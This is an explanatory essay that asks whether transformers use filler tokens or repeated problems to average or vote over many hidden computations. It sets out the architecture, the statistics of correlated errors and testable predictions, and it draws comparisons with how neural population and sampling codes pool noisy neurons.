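# Do transformers average many hidden computations across filler or repeated tokens?

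## Extra token positions and the averaging hypothesis

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Given an arithmetic problem, it can write out its working first, which researchers call chain of thought (CoT), or it can give an *immediate answer* with no written reasoning. Immediate answers are wrong more often. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many recent models get more of them right when *filler tokens*, meaningless text such as rows of dots, a count from 1 to 300, or lorem ipsum, are placed between the question and the answer. Repeating the question (*problem repeats*) has much the same effect.

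The gain is odd because filler contains no information about the problem. The count from 1 to 300, for example, is the same for every question. But filler does add positions in the text at which the network runs its calculations. One guess, which we can call *hidden ensemble inference*, is that the network estimates the same quantity at several positions, with errors that differ at least partly, and combines the estimates, much as a surveyor averages several readings. Whether a model could do this, and what resources it would need, depends on how it processes a text.

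### How a transformer processes a text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Before a transformer processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each token has its own *token position*, and at every position the network keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V3, a large model whose weights anyone can download, has about 60 layers and uses vectors with about 7,000 entries.

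A layer is one round of calculation, and the rounds run in a fixed order. They add to the vectors and do not replace them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer *l* in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The letter h stands for the *residual stream*, the set of vectors, one at each position, that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network inside the layer that works on each position using only the vector at that position. Attention (Attn) is the part that moves information between positions.

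Attention works by a kind of lookup. The model computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. An attention head, one of several units that run in parallel in a layer, compares the query at one position with the keys at others. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to one and returns the weighted average of the values. A head that gives fifty positions equal weight returns the mean of their values. Hidden ensemble inference therefore needs no special mechanism, since attention already averages across positions, but it is unclear whether the values at filler positions are estimates of the same quantity.

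Chatbots and similar text generators run on decoder-only transformers, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions (causal masking). The vectors at earlier positions therefore don't change as the text grows, so software can store their keys and values in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. When the user fixes the filler in advance, work done at a filler position can reach the answer only through this cache.

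After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 129,000 in DeepSeek V3), and software picks the next token from those scores. An immediate one-token answer therefore comes from a single pass through the layers. A longer number takes one more pass for each additional token, but the model still has to produce the first digits on the first pass.

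### More width, no more depth

The grid represents a toy transformer with three layers and six positions, which hold three question tokens, two dots, and a cue for the answer. Each cell gives the number of rounds of calculation that led to it.

| | 1: "48" | 2: "×" | 3: "77" | 4: "." | 5: "." | 6: "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 (gives the answer) |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
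| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part of the question within reach | 48 | 48 × | all | all | all | all |

Each cell takes input from the row below it, in its own column and the columns to the left. The filler dots increase the number of columns from four to six and the number of cells from twelve to eighteen. They don't add depth, because the answer comes from the top right cell and no path to that cell passes through more than three layers. For example, a path can run from the first dot in layer 1 to the second dot in layer 2 and then to the answer cue in layer 3, but it still passes through three layers, the same number as a path straight up the last column.

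The grid also shows a limitation of the averaging idea. In layer 3 the answer position reads what the dots hold after layer 2, so layer 3's computation at the dots can't affect the answer. Only four of the six extra cells can, and an attempt at a dot has to finish at least one layer sooner than an attempt at the answer position. In a network of 60 layers the loss may be slight, though pooling the attempts and any processing afterwards also take layers.

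Written reasoning lets a model do more steps in sequence than filler does. The top layer's output becomes a token, which enters at the bottom of the next column, so a calculation that has used all three layers can continue through three more. A filler dot can't carry a result back to the bottom layer, because the dot is the same whatever the layers above it computed. The essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to enlarging a model's layers and chain of thought to adding layers.

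Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved a version of this for a slightly idealised transformer. They showed that if the number of layers is fixed and padding (blank tokens after the input) can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, the networks recognise exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. To solve problems outside TC⁰, the networks need to run a block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore treats padding as workspace and repetition as the source of sequential depth.

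The proof is also relevant to averaging because TC⁰ circuits contain gates that take a majority vote over their inputs. A padded transformer of fixed depth can therefore compute a vote among many positions, provided its arithmetic is precise enough to count the votes. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that if numerical precision stays constant, a network with any polynomial number of blank tokens remains inside AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. This limit hardly matters for a vote among a hundred dots. All these theorems concern what some choice of weights could compute, and training may never produce those weights.

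Filler can also help with tasks that don't look parallel. A commenter on the essay about sequential reasoning pointed out that a model might be unable to complete a step within three layers unless many positions share the work. Sharing it would leave the later layers free for the next step. A gain on multi-step arithmetic is therefore not evidence that filler has added depth. It is also consistent with averaging, since the extra width could help by pooling several unreliable attempts at one step.

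The position of the filler also matters. If the two dots are moved to the front, the grid still has eighteen cells, but the dot columns are now to the left of the question and can't attend to any of it. Their vectors are therefore the same whatever the question is. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, inferred that filler at the start of a prompt should not improve performance. Brauer and colleagues confirmed this on their tasks, where performance improved only when the filler was between the question and the answer.

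### Who proposed averaging, and in what form

The averaging idea goes back at least to 2023, when Kshitij Sachan asked why extra width should help with a task such as adding a list of numbers, which seems to need one step after another. He speculated that the model's addition might be noisy, and that filler might let it repeat the addition and average out some of the noise. He included this guess to show how strange it would be if filler helped with a wide variety of tasks. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites his early filler experiments.

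A reader of the Redwood Research blog came to a similar idea from a different puzzle. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, had reported that filler and repeats also help with questions that chain facts together. An example is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death: the model has to recall the age first, and only then can it look up the element with that number. The second lookup has to wait for the first, so the question does not split into parts that could run at the same time. The reader suggested that the model might run the whole chain many times over, each thread with a low chance of success. As long as the right answer is likelier than any one wrong answer, an internal majority vote will favour it, and more room means more threads. (The same reader also had a duller guess, that repetition simply makes the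 task more salient.)

The other statement comes from a comment on Greenblatt's 2025 post. Greenblatt had interpreted the gains as very basic "meta-cognition", meaning that the model decides somewhat flexibly what to think about. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was possible. In written reasoning, a model looks at the strategies it has already used and tries another. If it also does this internally, filler would give it "a slight best-of-N type boost", where best-of-N means making N attempts and keeping the best. Greenblatt agreed that the cause could be something less interesting than meta-cognition.

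These proposals describe different mechanisms. Averaging requires a numerical answer, such as a sum, and can produce a number that no single position held. Voting also works for names and letters, but near misses don't count toward the correct answer. Best-of-N requires a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In the commenter's version, later attempts also respond to earlier ones. This uses up layers, because a position can respond only to what an earlier position held in the layer below. None of the proposals came with a test.

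### Noise in a network that has no dice

Sachan's guess depends on noise, and the majority vote depends on threads that succeed or fail by chance. A transformer's forward pass has neither in the ordinary sense, because the same text and weights produce the same vectors every time, apart from small rounding differences between runs. The software may then pick the output token at random, but only after the pass is finished.

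Noise therefore has to mean error, the difference between the value a position holds and the true value. For a given prompt, the error at each position is fixed. It varies between problems and may vary between positions, but only the variation between positions is useful for averaging.

Positions can differ because their tokens differ, as "17" and "18" start out as different vectors. They also differ in their place in the sequence and in the context they can see. The fortieth dot in a row can attend to the thirty-nine dots before it, while the first dot has none before it, so even identical dots are not perfect copies of each other. Merrill and Sabharwal give their idealised transformer no explicit position encoding, because causal masking is enough for the network to recover position.

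*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that neighbouring filler positions receive exactly the same inputs, except for their place in the sequence and the filler token itself. They also share every weight. If the network tends to drop a carry in 48 × 77, it may well drop it at both the twelfth dot and the thirteenth, and averaging two identical wrong products doesn't correct the error. The tendency of two estimates to be wrong in the same way, called *error correlation*, limits how much averaging can help. For averaging to explain the effect of filler, the positions have to be similar enough to estimate the same thing but different enough to err in different directions. That combination is fairly demanding, and nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

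### Rival explanations and ways of looking inside

The main rival to the averaging hypothesis is *divided computation*, in which positions do different parts of one computation and a later step combines them. For example, a model might check many combinations of numbers at once and then pick the one that fits. Repeating a problem could also help because every word of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, while early words in the first copy can't attend to later ones. Some of the gain may not require the extra positions to work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found a case in which the gain persisted even when the filler could not attend to anything before it. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) traces similar gains to a redistribution of the network's internal activity.

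A rise in accuracy fits all of these accounts, and more than one may be true of the same model. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what the filler positions hold and whether the answer depends on it. Barez and colleagues describe the standard methods for doing this.

The *logit lens* applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to get probabilities for words. It shows what a researcher can recover from the vector, which may not be what the model goes on to use. It can also mislead when the middle layers store information in a different format from the final layer.

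*Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. A *cache transplant* does this with the KV cache at chosen positions. If the answer shifts towards that of the run the cache came from, the stored content causally affects the answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as an intermediate sum, from the model's internal vectors. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the vectors contain the fact, though later layers may not use it.

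## What averaging across positions would look like in numbers

Looking inside the filler positions can test the averaging hypothesis only if the hypothesis rules out some possible results. A little algebra shows which ones. It starts with the attention head, the part of the network that would do the averaging.

### Attention as a weighted mean

Suppose a model has to find a number m, and that after some layer each of k filler positions holds its own estimate of it. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, xⱼ = m + eⱼ, stored as the length of the position's vector along one direction. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer parts, define the values that attention averages as linear functions of the vectors at their positions. Along the matching direction the output is therefore

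a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ = m + (a₁e₁ + … + aₖeₖ)

where a₁ to aₖ are the attention weights. The true value comes through whole because the weights add up to one, while errors of opposite sign cancel.

An attention head can easily weight all positions equally, because a query that is always zero gives every position the same score. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) also constructs a head that averages over one chosen run of positions and almost ignores the rest, as averaging over filler requires.

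Averaging reduces error less when the weights are unequal. If the estimates at k positions have independent errors of variance s², and a head gives them weights a₁, …, aₖ, the error in its output has variance s²(a₁² + … + aₖ²). *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) derives this result for attention in diffusion models. Ten equal weights reduce the variance to 10% of s². A head that puts half its weight on one position and spreads the rest evenly over nine others reduces it only to 28%, the same as averaging about 3.6 estimates equally.

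The answer position also splits its attention between the filler and the rest of the prompt. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that about 18% of that attention went to a filler of 100 dots. This split shrinks m and the errors by the same factor, so later layers could scale the estimate back up, but whatever the head reads from the rest of the prompt is mixed into it.

The same attention head can average numbers or take a vote among them, depending on how the network represents numbers. If numbers are evenly spaced along a line, the mean of the vectors for 48 and 50 is the vector for 49. If each number has its own direction, the mean contains half of "48", half of "50" and no "49", and a later layer that picks the strongest direction is in effect counting votes.

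### How correlated errors limit the gain

Let every error have mean zero and variance s², and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of s² and k(k−1) covariances of rs², and dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

Var = [ks² + k(k−1)rs²] / k² = s²(r + (1−r)/k)

The first term, s²r, is error that all the positions share, so adding positions doesn't reduce it. The rest shrinks as 1/k. Averaging k correlated estimates therefore reduces error only as much as averaging k/(1 + (k−1)r) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this limit to language models that answer the same question many times. The limit comes from survey statistics, where several people from one household provide less information than the same number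 of strangers. The formula also holds when some pairs are more correlated than others, with r as the average over all pairs. This matters here because neighbouring dots are presumably more alike than distant ones.

If a task has whole-number answers and the model rounds its estimate, the answer is right when the error is under 0.5. With normally distributed errors and s = 1, a single estimate is right 38% of the time. The table gives the accuracy after averaging.

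| Estimates averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% | 44% |
| 5 | 74% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 50% |
| 30 | 99% | 71% | 51% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |
| no limit | 100% | 74% | 52% |

A modest correlation does a lot of damage. At r = 0.2, an endless row of positions does no better than five independent estimates.

By the same formula, ten positions achieve 90% of the possible reduction in variance and thirty achieve 97%, whatever r is. If each filler token carried one estimate, accuracy should hardly change beyond the first few dozen tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems still rose from 49% to 51% when the filler count grew from 30 to 300. The difference is small, but if it is real, either many tokens carry no estimate of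 their own or neighbouring ones carry nearly the same estimate.

The errors for any one prompt are fixed, so r has to measure how the errors at two positions vary together across many problems. The errors also have to be signed, because a hard problem tends to make both positions wrong even when one is too high and the other too low, and those errors cancel. Scoring positions only as right or wrong would make shared difficulty look like shared error, and the mistake could be large. In Bay and Yearick's data on 500 competition problems, the correlation between repeated attempts scored as right or wrong was 0.40, nearly all of it because some problems were harder than others. Within a problem, the correlation was about 0.0007.

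### What the measured gains would require

We can solve the formula for r to find how low it must be for averaging to explain a measured gain. Filler and repeats each raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. In the rounding model, that rise requires the error variance to fall by only a quarter, which averaging many estimates can achieve even at r = 0.75. Averaging across strongly correlated positions would produce about this much improvement, so a small gain is not evidence against averaging.

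Brauer and colleagues measured a much larger gain on systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61%. For averaging to explain the whole gain, the variance would have to fall by 78%, so r could be at most 0.22. That seems low for near-identical dots processed with the same weights. For comparison, Bay and Yearick cite an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine different models used as judges. These limits assume normal errors and would change for another error distribution, but they suggest that averaging is a less plausible explanation for the large gains than for the small ones.

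Estimates at filler positions also have to be ready some layers before the end, so their errors are probably larger than those of an estimate that uses every layer. With r = 0.2, the mean of ten early estimates beats one late estimate if the early errors are less than 1.9 times as large. With r = 0.8, they must be less than 1.1 times as large. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled facts, Brauer and colleagues could read the sum only in the last layers, just before the answer. That leaves few layers for averaging several sums, although the recalled facts appeared earlier and could in principle be averaged.

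### Networks in which averaging does occur

Some researchers have deliberately built averaging into language models, and their results give an idea of what to expect. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models that run each input through the same weights up to eight times in parallel, with a different learned prefix each time, and combine the outputs in a learned weighted average. For an equally weighted average, they derived that the reducible part of the prediction error is proportional to the same factor as above, r + (1−r)/P, where P is the number of parallel runs.

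If the correlation r between runs were fixed, each doubling of the number of runs, P, would bring half the improvement of the one before. Chen and colleagues instead measured similar gains from one to two runs, two to four, and four to eight, so r was probably not constant. On Python code, eight runs helped about as much as making the model 1.8 times larger. Since even a network trained to average departed from the predicted curve, the exact shape of a filler curve is weak evidence about whether a model is averaging.

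Adding more estimates can also make results worse. In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) combined up to eight parallel streams in a small model and trained them to differ. They proved that if the average correlation grows as streams are added, the error first falls and then rises. On tests of made-up or misleading statements, two, four or eight streams worked best, depending on the test, but a single stream did best on most tests of factual recall.

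In the rounding example, suppose r starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.01 with each added estimate. Accuracy then peaks at about 66% with ten estimates and falls back to 52% with forty. Averaging could therefore be consistent with the decline that sometimes follows very long filler. The mechanism would have to differ a little in an ordinary transformer, because causal masking prevents later dots from changing earlier ones. Later dots would have to repeat the earlier dots' estimates, and the averaging head would have to give those repeats full weight instead of ignoring them.

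Some evidence suggests that ordinary models also average without being built to, though across layers rather than positions. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the depth-dependent part of a model's loss falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern, but so could a process in which each layer takes a small step along a smooth path. To distinguish the two, they compared the changes that neighbouring layers make to the same vector, which should point in similar directions on a smooth path. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the changes were only weakly related, which fits averaging better. The team didn't consider this conclusive, and trained toy networks of both kinds before settling on averaging. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026)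 has since traced the behaviour to the nonlinearity in attention. The case is a useful precedent because both mechanisms fitted the performance curve, and only the internal vectors could distinguish them.

### Voting over discrete answers

Averaging works well when errors are small and fall on both sides of the correct value. The noisy addition that Sachan imagined in *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* might produce errors like that, but many arithmetic mistakes don't fit this pattern. If nine positions hold 3,696, the correct product of 48 × 77, and a tenth drops a carry and holds 3,596, the mean is 3,686, while the most common value is still 3,696.

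Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if it isn't the majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a right answer that appears only 20% of the time and still wins because the wrong answers all differ from one another.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, put a number on how quickly the vote becomes reliable. Let the right answer have probability p₁ on each attempt, let the wrong answers have probabilities p₂ to p_K, and take N independent attempts. If p₁ is the largest, then

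P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pᵢ)²)

with the sum running over the wrong answers. If some wrong answer has a higher probability pᵢ than the right one, then

P(vote is right) ≤ exp(−N(√pᵢ − √p₁)²)

Both bounds come from comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each attempt scores +1 if it gives that wrong answer, −1 if it gives the right one and 0 otherwise. The wrong answer can tie or win only if the total is at least zero. By the Chernoff bound, the probability of this is at most (1 − (√p₁ − √pᵢ)²)ᴺ, which is no larger than the exponential above. Adding these limits for all the wrong answers gives the first bound. The second comes from the same argument with the two answers swapped.

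Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. With 100 votes, a lower bound on the vote's accuracy is 96%. With ten votes, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. An exact count for three votes, with ties broken at random, gives 34%, only slightly above the 30% for a single attempt. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a simpler bound that uses only the gap between the two most common answers, but it guarantees just 5% for the same 100 votes.

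These figures are optimistic for filler positions, which don't make independent attempts, because correlated votes carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The probabilities also have to represent how often each answer appears across many positions or many wordings of the filler. The same condition still applies, so adding positions won't help if most of them favour the same wrong answer.

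### Why accuracy levels off and some right answers turn wrong

With enough votes, the winning answer on each problem is the one the model gives most often, so accuracy on a whole test levels off at the share of problems where that answer is right. Bay and Yearick measured this ceiling for separately sampled written solutions. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, found the right answer at least once in 10,000 tries on essentially every problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but its accuracy with voting levelled off at 87%.

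On 500 harder problems, a smaller Llama model was right 27% of the time with one attempt. Voting, which takes the most common answer across attempts, raised accuracy to about 45% by the 64th attempt. Further attempts barely helped, though the right answer appeared among the 256 attempts on 88% of the problems. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. So on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the right answer had no majority but was still the most common because the errors were scattered.

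Below the ceiling, voting lowers accuracy on some problems. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and one wrong answer has probability 0.4. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but by the second bound, a vote of 500 attempts is right less than 3% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) took nine written attempts per problem from each of two models. A wrong answer outvoted the right one on 27 to 28% of problems. On 6.6% of problems, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote.

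Averaging numbers causes reversals too. In the rounding example with r = 0.2, suppose the answer without filler is one of ten estimates and the answer with filler is their mean. Nearly 38% of problems then go from wrong to right, and just over 10% go from right to wrong. Real models show both kinds of change. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled facts, filler turned about 9% of the answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was only about three percentage points, so roughly 6% must have gone from right to wrong. This is weak support for averaging, because almost any change to a prompt produces some reversals.

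### Four predictions

Hidden ensemble inference makes the following predictions, some of which its rivals share.

1. Accuracy should rise smoothly with the number of filler positions and then level off. Divided computation predicts this as well, since extra positions stop helping once every part of the work has a place. If filler merely redistributes the network's internal activity, that effect could also reach a limit.

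2. Varied filler should help more than identical filler, because different tokens should make the errors less alike. In the rounding example, lowering r from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 42% to 52%. Divided computation predicts a weaker version, since positions that differ may find it easier to take on different parts. Redistribution would make the type of filler matter, but not its variety as such. The evidence so far isn't encouraging for averaging: Opus 4.5 scored 50% with a repeated "…" and 51% with either counting or lorem ipsum.

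3. The same value should be readable at many positions, with errors that partly differ. Divided computation predicts different values at different positions, and redistribution gives no reason to expect the value at all. However, a network could also compute the value once and copy it to many positions. The copies would then share the same error, so the distinctive part of the prediction is the difference between the errors.

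4. Removing positions should lower accuracy gradually, and it should matter little which ones go. With r = 0.2, cutting ten estimates to five lowers accuracy only from 66% to 60%. Under divided computation, losing a position that holds a needed part should ruin the answer, while losing an idle one should cost nothing. Copies of a single value would soften the loss in the same way as separate estimates, and redistribution could also fade gradually as the filler gets shorter.

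## How brains pool noisy neurons and sample possibilities

Single neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are very noisy, yet perception is fairly precise. Neuroscientists have therefore long studied how a brain could combine many unreliable signals, and two of their theories resemble hidden ensemble inference. A *population code* represents one value through the joint activity of many noisy neurons. In a *sampling code*, the activity at each moment is one draw from the possible answers, and the spread of the draws represents uncertainty. If transformers used similar codes, the filler positions would contain different things under each one.

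### Tuning curves and noise

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron in MT, a visual area that specialises in motion, typically fires fastest for one direction of movement and more slowly for directions further away. Its *tuning curve* gives its average response to each direction. On any one trial the response differs from the average, and Abbott and Dayan write the spike count of neuron i as

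rᵢ = fᵢ(x) + ηᵢ

where x is the stimulus, fᵢ is the tuning curve and ηᵢ is random noise with mean zero.

Individual neurons are very noisy. *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1994) shows how one MT neuron in a monkey responded to 210 presentations of the same moving dots. The firing rate rose and fell in step with the pattern, but the times of individual spikes were close to random. Across studies of the visual cortex, the variance of the spike count is about 1.5 times its mean, so the count for a neuron that averages ten spikes has a standard deviation of about four.

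Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, argue that the brain uses many neurons because it doesn't have time to wait for one neuron to fire enough spikes for a good estimate. A neuron that fires 40 spikes per second produces four on average in a tenth of a second, but the count could be anything from zero to eight. The average over 100 such neurons would nearly always fall between 3.6 and 4.4 if their noise were independent.

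### Why about a hundred neurons are enough

Experiments had shown that a single neuron can detect subtle changes in a stimulus about as well as the whole animal can. If the animal averages over many neurons, it should do much better than any one of them. To find out why it doesn't, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded from pairs of neurons simultaneously while presenting the same stimuli repeatedly. The two neurons' spike counts tended to rise and fall together, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.12.

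Even this weak correlation severely limits pooling. By the variance formula for correlated estimates, a pool of any size with r = 0.12 can do no better than about eight independent neurons. Zohary and colleagues expressed this limit in terms of signal-to-noise ratio, which can't exceed 1/√r times that of one neuron, or 2.9 times here. Fifty neurons reach 93% of that limit and a hundred reach 97%. In their 1994 review, Shadlen and Newsome estimated that averaging stops helping at roughly 100 neurons, and suggested that pools of this size are the cortex's basic signalling units. They later estimated 50 to 100 neurons.

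The correlation is less certain than these figures suggest. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* cites the same experiments for values of 0.15 to 0.18 during a motion task. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) write in *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals* that with correlations of 0.15 to 0.20, even an unlimited pool is only two to three times as accurate as a single neuron.

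Shadlen and Newsome also explain why neurons have to share noise. If every neuron needed 100 inputs of its own, and each of those needed another 100, a single neuron three stages further on would depend on a million cells. Neurons therefore have to share inputs, and noise that arrives through a shared input can't be averaged away. In simulations of neurons that count their inputs and fire when the count reaches a threshold, they found that the correlation between two neurons was roughly

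r = 0.36 × (share of excitatory inputs in common) + 0.22 × (share of inhibitory inputs in common)

Excitatory inputs make a neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory inputs make it less likely. Two neurons that share 30% of both kinds of input would have a correlation of about 0.17. When they share all their inputs, the formula no longer applies and they fire identically, because the simulated neurons add no randomness of their own.

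Neighbouring filler dots are much closer to this last case, because they share both the question and the weights. The low correlations in the cortex come from neurons with mostly different inputs, so 0.12 is not a sensible guess for filler positions. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* makes the more general point that a large population of neurons that gets its input from a much smaller one inherits the noise in that input and can't contain more information than it received. In a transformer, the question arrives without noise, but if an early layer garbles a number in the question, every later dot may read the garbled version.

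### Noise that looks like a signal

When neurons have different tuning curves, the average correlation can be misleading. Suppose one neuron fires faster as an object moves to the right and another fires more slowly, and the brain reads the difference between their rates. Noise that raises both rates equally cancels out, but noise that raises one and lowers the other is harmful because it looks exactly like the object moving.

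Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, called this harmful kind *differential correlations*. They are proportional to the product of the slopes of the two neurons' tuning curves. The team found that only correlations of this kind limit the information in a large population, so removing other correlations doesn't necessarily help. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the limit as

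I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

where I₀ is the information without differential noise and ε is the strength of that noise. Information here means linear Fisher information, which is one over the variance of the best linear estimate of the stimulus. As neurons are added, I₀ can grow forever, but I never exceeds 1/ε.

The formula also applies to averaging filler estimates. Suppose k positions each estimate the same number, with error variance s² and correlation r between their errors. Setting I₀ = k/(s²(1−r)) and ε = s²r gives 1/I = s²(r + (1−r)/k), the variance of the mean from the previous section. Shared error is always harmful here because it shifts every estimate by the same amount, just as a change in the true value would.

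Measuring error correlation therefore requires comparing the errors in the estimates themselves, not whole vectors. The vectors at two dots could be nearly identical in most of their thousands of entries and still have independent errors along the direction that stores the estimate. They could also share the same error along that direction while looking quite different overall.

Differential correlations are hard to find in brains because they are probably very small compared with the harmless ones. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for their effect by recording hundreds of neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons, as the theory predicts, and the team estimated that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of it. The MT estimate was only a hundred or so neurons,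 probably because it describes a plain average over similar neurons, while an ideal reader can also use the differences between neurons.

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* notes that the theory's original proof covered only certain patterns of noise, and proves a more general version for when researchers record different-sized samples of one fixed population. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) simulated two neurons and found that differential correlations increased the mutual information between stimulus and response but reduced Fisher information. Mutual information covers the whole range of stimuli, whereas Fisher information measures how well a reader can detect a small change in the stimulus. A sum has to be right to the last digit, so the Fisher limit seems more relevant to arithmetic.

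### Adding spikes to combine evidence

In 2006, Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed that the neurons' activity encodes both a best guess and how certain that guess is, in what they called a probabilistic population code. In *The Redemption of Noise*, Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) describe how this changed the view of neural variability from a nuisance to part of how the brain represents probabilities.

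The simplest version assumes that each neuron's spike count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a given rate, and that the neurons' noise is independent. For a stimulus s, the probability of the counts r₁, r₂, … is then

log p(r | s) = Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) + a term that doesn't depend on s

If the tuning curves cover the range of stimuli evenly, the second sum is about the same for every s, so it can be dropped. The rest is linear in the spike counts.

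Suppose a second population has the same tuning curves but independent noise, and its spike counts are t₁, t₂, …. We combine independent evidence by multiplying probabilities, which means adding their logarithms, and the total is Σ (rᵢ + tᵢ) log fᵢ(s). A third population can therefore combine the evidence correctly by adding the two populations' spike counts, neuron by neuron.

This addition also gives the more reliable source more weight. With bell-shaped tuning curves of equal width w, the best estimate is the average of the neurons' preferred stimuli, weighted by their spike counts, and its variance is w² divided by the total number of spikes. If vision produces 30 spikes centred on 10° and hearing produces 10 spikes centred on 14°, the sum has 40 spikes centred on 11°, the average with vision weighted three to one, as Bayes' rule requires. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*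 notes that a linear combination of activity is optimal for a broad family of variability, so the result does not depend on exact Poisson noise.

However, the two sources must be independent. If both populations had received the same evidence, adding them would count it twice, doubling the apparent certainty without changing the estimate. This is a risk for filler positions because they all read the same question. An attention head avoids the problem at first by taking a mean instead of a sum, but later layers could scale the result up. If a model added evidence across filler tokens as though it were independent, more filler should make its probabilities more extreme without making it correspondingly more accurate.

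### Neural activity as samples

The other theory starts from the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world given the sensory evidence. Calculating it exactly is usually too hard, so engineers often use Monte Carlo methods, which draw random samples from the distribution. According to lecture notes from the Gershman Lab, the probability of a state is approximately the proportion of samples that match it.

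Hoyer and Hyvärinen's 2003 paper, *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, proposed that neurons' firing consists of samples from a posterior distribution. It described two ways this could work. One neuron's rate could fluctuate over time, so that each moment supplies a new sample. Or each neuron in a pool of identical cells could draw its own independent sample, so that the pool represents the whole distribution at once. The pool version, the one that resembles filler positions, is faster, but sampling over time needs far fewer cells and makes it easier to represent which values go together.

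To support the idea, Hoyer and Hyvärinen built a statistical model of small natural image patches using 80 model neurons, then drew 1,000 samples of the neurons' activity for each of 50 patches. The variance of each neuron's response rose with its mean, much as it does in real cortex, regardless of the patch. Researchers had often taken this pattern as a sign of meaningless noise. The fitted values didn't match the physiological ones, which Hoyer and Hyvärinen attributed partly to the simplicity of their model.

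Their other evidence came from ambiguous pictures such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing one way and then the other. The posterior for such a picture has two peaks, and perception jumps between them as a sampler would. This favours drawing samples one after another, because if a pool of neurons represented the whole distribution at once, people should be able to see both cubes together. Hoyer and Hyvärinen called this weak evidence against the pool version and any other code that represents a whole distribution instantly.

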